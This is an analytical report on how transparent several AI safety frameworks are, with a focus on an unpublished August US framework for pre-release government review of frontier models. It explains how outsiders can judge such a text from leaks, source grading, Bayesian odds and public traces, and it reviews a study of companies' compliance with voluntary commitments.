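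A reporter can easily check some of this in January by asking each company for its roadmap and the name of its auditor, and a refusal would be news. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a weak auditor on December 31. The auditor reports to the company's board, nobody has announced a duty to publish the findings, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

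The signature page also shows that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. By contrast, no public document identifies a developer that refuses to take part in the August framework.

### What openness cost

The EU's open drafting process was slow. The AI Act called for the Code to be ready by May 2, 2025, but it came out on July 10, more than nine months after drafting began. Providers had expected three months to study the final text before their duties took effect, and they got 23 days. A process on that scale could not have met the 60-day deadline in the June order. But the government chose that deadline, and it did not prevent officials from publishing the text once they had finished it.

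Open drafting also gives lobbyists more to oppose. SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 after technology companies and investors campaigned publicly against it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they also removed the attorney general's power to update key definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature, so California will be slower to update the definitions if AI development makes them obsolete.

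The EU and California texts got weaker, but openness was probably not the reason. Industry pressure also weakened the June order, cutting the access window from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it. The Joint Commitment, which companies drafted without outside comment, has no penalties. Anyone can follow the changes to the EU and California texts from one version to the next, whereas outsiders know about the A/B testing concession in the US government's private negotiations only because somebody told Politico.

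Even a public process can leave groups too little time to comment meaningfully on a new draft. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on SB 53 because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the previous week.

Publishing a threshold also lets companies stay just below it. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations might stop at 0.99 × 10^26 and avoid SB 53, with hardly any loss of capability. The EU has reduced this problem by letting the Commission designate models that fall below its threshold. A classified test of cyber capability is harder to evade this way, and cyber capability is closer to the actual danger than computing power is.

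Working quickly also has drawbacks. The White House produced the Joint Commitment in about a week, then took another nine weeks to add its first dates. Anyone could see that the deadlines were missing on the day Trump posted the text. If the August framework has a similar gap, only the companies and officials who have read it can point it out.

### Where the August framework stands

The August framework is the only one of the seven with a "no" in every column. The June order makes parts of the framework's design public, including the 30-day limit on the access window. But outsiders can learn something important about how each of the other six arrangements operates, even if only the names of the companies that signed.

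CAISI's agreements are the closest match to the August framework, since their terms are also unpublished. But an agreement between CAISI and Anthropic governs only those two, and both have a copy. The August framework is supposed to serve AI developers in general, yet developers that officials did not invite to the briefing have never seen it. Its secrecy therefore affects companies that might want to take part, as well as the outsiders who are mainly affected in the other cases.

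In other respects the August framework is fairly ordinary. Many frameworks have voluntary terms, and governments often draft them privately with the largest companies. Some published frameworks also have vague definitions, and even the EU lets companies keep most of their evidence confidential.

The Trump administration released the Joint Commitment within hours, signatures included, and did the same with the December dates, so it has no general objection to publishing AI safety texts. The Joint Commitment contains companies' promises about their own staff, auditors and boards, while the August framework also covers what officials do with a company's unreleased model, which is a more sensitive subject. But the EU's AI Office also receives sensitive information about unreleased models, under a Code that anyone can download.

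## How can a framework be assessed when its text is not available?

Outsiders can still learn a fair amount about the August framework from the public order behind it, from what attendees told reporters, and from what companies and officials have done since. These sources vary in quality, and several repeat one another. Six steps help to keep a rumour from turning into a fact:

1. List what the public order requires.
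2. Split news reports into single claims and grade the source of each.
3. Work out how many of the sources are independent.
4. Ask what else should be visible if a claim is true, and look for it.
5. Write down every reading that fits the evidence.
6. Name the finding that would change the verdict.

Two good test cases are the claims that the framework leaves out open-weight models and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities.

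### Start with the order

If the agencies followed Section 3 of Trump's June order, readers can infer some features of the framework without a leak. The table lists each instruction with the public evidence that officials carried it out.

| Instruction in the order | Public evidence that officials carried it out |
|---|---|
| Build a classified process for testing cyber capability | None found |
| Set the threshold for covered models | Indirect: officials have cleared partners for "a covered model" |
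| Finish a framework within 60 days | A file dated July 31 and an official's statement |
| Design it "with AI developers" | Press reports that three companies edited a draft |
| Let developers ask whether a model is covered | None found |
| Let developers give access for up to 30 days | Altman confirmed a review of Astra, but not under which arrangement |
| Let developers help choose trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies about cleared partners |

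"None found" is weak evidence of failure, especially for a classified benchmark, which officials would hide if it existed.

The evidence for the threshold is odd because, according to Bot Mutiny, the messages about partners for a covered model start on June 25, five weeks before the deadline for setting the threshold. The NSA may have set it early, or officials may have called a model "covered" without a threshold. Whoever wrote the index in October may also have applied the later term to earlier messages.

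The order also helps in judging leaks. A report that the framework allows 30 days of access needs little evidence, because the order provides for that. A report that the framework contains a mandatory licence would need much more, because such a licence would contradict clause (c). The order does not address open models, so it gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim that the framework leaves them out.

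### Split the reports into claims and grade each source

A single sentence in a news story can contain several claims. The Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) says the framework applies to closed US models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, based on performance benchmarks. This sentence contains four claims: the covered models are closed, they are American, the relevant abilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and benchmarks measure those abilities.

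Axios supports the first claim but refers more broadly to "national security risks" where Ramkumar specifies hacking. Dahlkamp and colleagues also describe a focus on US developers and cybersecurity. Only Ramkumar mentions the benchmarks. If Ramkumar is right about hacking, the reported definition is closer to the order's cyber threshold than Axios's wording suggests, and a model that was dangerous only in biology would meet neither the definition nor the threshold.

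The next question is how each source could know.

| Kind of source | Example | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | The June order | Exact wording | Outsiders lack it for the August framework |
| An official record about the text | The index of withheld records | Title, date and length | Officials wrote it to justify withholding |
| A participant on the record | Altman on the Astra review | Whether an event took place | An interest in looking cooperative |
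| Anonymous people with knowledge of the briefing | Axios' sources | Contents | Memory, and unknown motives |
| A named commentator | Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist | Interpretation | May never have seen the text |
| A rewrite of another outlet's story | Many articles from August 5 | Finding the original | Looks like confirmation |

A named source isn't necessarily well informed. Hoefer told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", which is a sensible description, but anyone could have drawn it from the June order.

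Descriptions of anonymous sources also need close reading. Axios cited "sources briefed on meetings", who may not have attended any. Dahlkamp and colleagues cited three people "familiar with the policy". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese report from the news outlet Yicai, attributes its information about the exemption for open models to two people who were at the meeting, but doesn't make clear who interviewed them. Yicai may have had better access than its American rivals, or "familiar with" may have become "attended" as the story passed between newsrooms, so it's safer not to count this as an eyewitness account.

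Readers can also test a report on the parts they can check. Mitchell dates the June order to June 3 instead of June 2. 高 says the government and the trusted partners share the same 30 days, but under the order the government goes first. Such errors are a reason to rely less on a report's exact wording, but a poor reason to dismiss it, since a reporter can get a date wrong and still have an excellent source.

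### Count sources, not articles

Suppose a reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that the framework leaves out open models. Suppose also that a newsroom would report this 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A report is then three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each independent report multiplies the odds by three.

| Evidence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
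|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three reports from one shared source | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three reports with a 10% chance of a shared source | About 9 to 1 | 90% |

The last row may be surprising, but three newsrooms working independently would all report a false claim only 0.8% of the time (20% × 20% × 20%), while three relying on the same source would all do so 20% of the time. Even a small chance of a shared source therefore accounts for most of the chance that three matching reports are wrong.

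Three people who recall the same meeting fall between these cases. If one of them misheard, the other two can correct the mistake. But if an official described the text loosely, all three heard the same loose description. Their agreement then adds little to a single report, and the odds stay near 3 to 1 for that kind of error.

At least seven articles reported the exclusion of open models within about a day of the August 4 briefing. TechCentral.ie (2026) credits Axios, Axios' later story on China repeats its own earlier one, and the sources for 高's article are uncertain. The other four, from Axios, Politico, the Wall Street Journal and the Daily Signal, all trace back to the same briefing.

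The reports probably didn't all rely on one person, because each had something the others lacked. Axios reported the clause about released models, the Journal reported the benchmarks, and the Daily Signal reported that officials were considering an expansion. The combined odds should therefore be better than 3 to 1, but far below the 81 to 1 that four independent reports would give. About 5 to 1 seems reasonable.

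### Look for traces outside the press

A trace is useful evidence for a claim about a framework only if it would be unlikely were the claim false. For example, if the framework leaves out open models, an American developer should be able to publish a powerful open-weight model without a government review, and its system card should mention no review. But the same could happen if the framework covered open models, because the developer could decline to take part. Such a release would therefore hardly change the odds that the framework leaves out open models.

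The opposite finding would be much more informative. If a developer's system card said that the government had reviewed an open-weight model as a covered frontier model, that would be strong evidence against the claim, unless officials had since expanded the framework.

The lack of any known correction also supports the claim. Nvidia had staff at the briefing and a strong interest in the rules for open models. If four newsrooms had got this wrong, Nvidia or the White House would have had a reason to correct them. If four months without a correction are twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1, or 91%. These inputs are guesses, but stating them lets a critic see which one to dispute.

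Other claims can be checked by comparing government and company statements. The government's index describes partners that officials have "cleared". OpenAI, in its GPT-5.6 announcement as quoted by the Center for American Progress, referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Both accounts indicate that partners' names were shared, and this point is well supported because the two sides have different motives. It is less certain who had the final say in June, since OpenAI's wording suggests that it informed officials, while the index suggests that officials gave approval.

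Budget requests may later provide evidence of regular testing, because the June order depends on existing appropriations and agencies that test regularly should eventually ask for more staff and computing power. The absence of a request would be more informative for CISA, which has a public budget, than for the NSA, which keeps most of its spending secret. Court filings are also worth watching, because an official risks more by making a mistake in a sworn declaration than in an anonymous comment to a reporter.

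Some predictions are weaker tests of a source's accuracy than they seem. Attendees told Semafor that officials would hold a public event for the framework later in August. If no event took place, officials most likely changed their plans, which has no bearing on whether the attendees described the text accurately.

### State the range and what would change it

Several readings of the open-model claim fit the evidence:

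- The text leaves out every open-weight model, wherever its developer is based.
- The text covers only closed US models, so foreign models fall outside whether they are open or closed.
- The exclusion is temporary, which would fit Mitchell's report that officials were considering an expansion.
- Officials described open models as exempt, but the written definition only uses the word "closed-source" and leaves borderline cases unsettled.

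On every reading, officials were not asking for open-weight models in August, but the readings differ on whether a company such as Nvidia could volunteer one. The 91% therefore applies to the weaker claim that officials presenting the framework on August 4 did not ask developers to submit open-weight models. The stronger claim, that the framework bars such models from review, is much less certain. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

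The wording of the definition would show whether the claim is correct. Without it, an official announcement of an expansion or a message clearing partners for an open-weight model would change the conclusion. The claim also becomes less reliable over time, because officials were already considering changing the rule on the day they presented it.

### Why a missing provision is harder to establish

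Axios' sources also said that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A missing definition is harder to report reliably than one that is present, because an attendee had to read all seven pages with that question in mind rather than notice one passage. Nobody could take a copy home to check.

An attendee's memory can be much stronger evidence of what the text contains than of what it lacks. Suppose an attendee has a 60% chance of remembering a definition if the text contains one, and a 5% chance of wrongly remembering one if it doesn't. If the odds start even, an attendee who remembers a definition makes them 12 to 1 that it exists (60% against 5%), or 92%. An attendee who remembers none makes them only about 2.4 to 1 that it is missing (95% against 40%), or 70%.

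Accounts from more people who saw officials present the framework help if those people paid attention to different things, but help much less if the officials skipped a page, because everyone would have missed the same passage.

A provision may also be in another document. Trump put the capability threshold in clause (a) of the June order and the framework in clause (b), so officials didn't need to repeat a score in the framework. The framework is therefore more likely to lack a number, and the omission is less serious. The scheme as a whole could have a precise definition that the companies haven't seen.

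The word "clear" is also a difficulty because it expresses a judgement. Ramkumar reported that performance benchmarks play a part, but also that developers and the White House might interpret the general definition differently. The most likely reading is that the text mentions benchmarks without naming a test or a score, which would fit both accounts. The text could also have no definition at all, or a precise one in a passage the sources didn't see.

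Companies' behaviour can partly show whether a withheld framework clearly defines which models it covers. Ramkumar's sources expected that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not. If two developers with similarly capable closed models reached opposite conclusions about whether they were covered, that would be good evidence that the definition is vague. If every company submitted its models, that would show little, because some might do so only as a precaution. If a developer quoted a score that officials had given it, that would disprove the claim that companies have nothing precise to go on.

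The report that the framework has no process for public incident reports needs the same care, since some other document could contain one.

### What researchers can do with a public text

Researchers who have the text can replace much of this guesswork with a checklist. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the text. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four indicators, including whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams.

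Wang and colleagues gave a company a 1 if its own published documents showed that it met an indicator, and a 0 if they found insufficient evidence. They used what companies had disclosed by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

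| Group or company | Score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies, average | 53.3% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023, average | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023, average | 44.6% |
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to models.

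A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well, not disclose how, and score zero. High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking and related methods was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The average among the eight companies that do make them was 83.9%.

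Readers can check the study's arithmetic, which they can't do with an attendee's memory of a briefing. Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the three indicators, and the other five met at most two each. Together the companies can have earned no more than 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%, so the 22.9% must be a mistake.

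A public text also lets researchers follow changes in wording. In July 2023, the White House commitments covered models more powerful than any in the industry. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A company that trailed its rivals could therefore no longer treat its new models as outside the commitments.

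The method would fail on the August framework because there is no published text from which to take indicators. The rule against using leaks would also exclude nearly all the evidence about its contents. A checklist could be based on the June order, but it would mostly measure whether officials followed Trump's instructions and couldn't measure whether companies keep to the unpublished terms.

Earlier projects found other ways to work with limited disclosure. For a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues compare their results with hers, and the two assessments largely agree. This is reassuring because the methods differ, although both relied on information from the companies.

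Wang and colleagues also survey the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to score how much developers disclose. Outsiders could assess the August framework this way, because they don't need the text to see a refusal to disclose. Imperfect scores can also be useful. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights. The study drew on interviews with people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information.

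All these methods depend on someone disclosing information. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad policies, but those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California responds by requiring companies to publish evidence while the technology develops. The August framework may also produce evidence, but only officials and the companies under review can learn from it.

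### Which questions need the text

Some questions about the framework concern events, which leave evidence even when the text is unavailable. But it is impossible to tell whether officials follow a rule, or whether it is a good one, without knowing the rule.

| Question | Can outsiders answer it without the text? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Do officials review models before release? | Yes | Statements by companies, official correspondence |
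| Which developers take part? | Partly | Developers' own disclosures; silence could mean either |
| Do reviews delay releases? | Partly | Launch plans that predate the government's request |
| Do officials follow their own procedure? | No | The text and records of actual reviews |
| Do officials treat companies equally? | No | The text and records from several companies |
| Is the threshold sound? | No | The classified tests and their results |

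For example, traces of a framework aren't enough to establish whether officials treat developers equally. Suppose officials examined one developer's model for five days and another's for 30. That might be favouritism, but the second model might have been more dangerous, or the first developer might have offered only five days, as the June order allows. An outsider would need the text to see which factors officials are supposed to consider, and the case records to see whether they considered them.

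Even the framework's text might not be enough to assess the threshold, because the tests are in a separate classified process. Outsiders can still criticise the design. Using only the public order, the Federation of American Scientists objected that the same official sets the standard and applies it. But outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low. They may find out that it is too high when a model that escaped review causes serious damage. A threshold that is too low will lead officials to carry out unnecessary reviews, which the public may never notice.

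### Common errors

- Treating an official summary as the text. Readers can see where the White House fact sheet departs from the June order only because the order is public. A summary of the August framework could be just as far off without outsiders knowing.
- Treating a draft as the final version. BGR's comparison of the May draft with the signed order shows how much can change late on, so a leaked July draft of the framework would be an unreliable guide to the final wording.
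- Taking a reporter's shorthand for a rule. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, was among those who counted the access window back from public release.
- Choosing between reports that can both be true. The Semafor report that leading companies hadn't seen the details before the briefing is compatible with the reports that three of them had edited a draft.
- Reading "no comment" as a confirmation or a denial. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the framework. It might well have done so whether the reports were right or wrong.
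- Assuming that a secret text must be a bad one. An administration that prefers to keep its procedures private would withhold a careful framework as readily as a careless one. The secrecy is a fair target for criticism, but it is weak evidence about what the seven pages contain.
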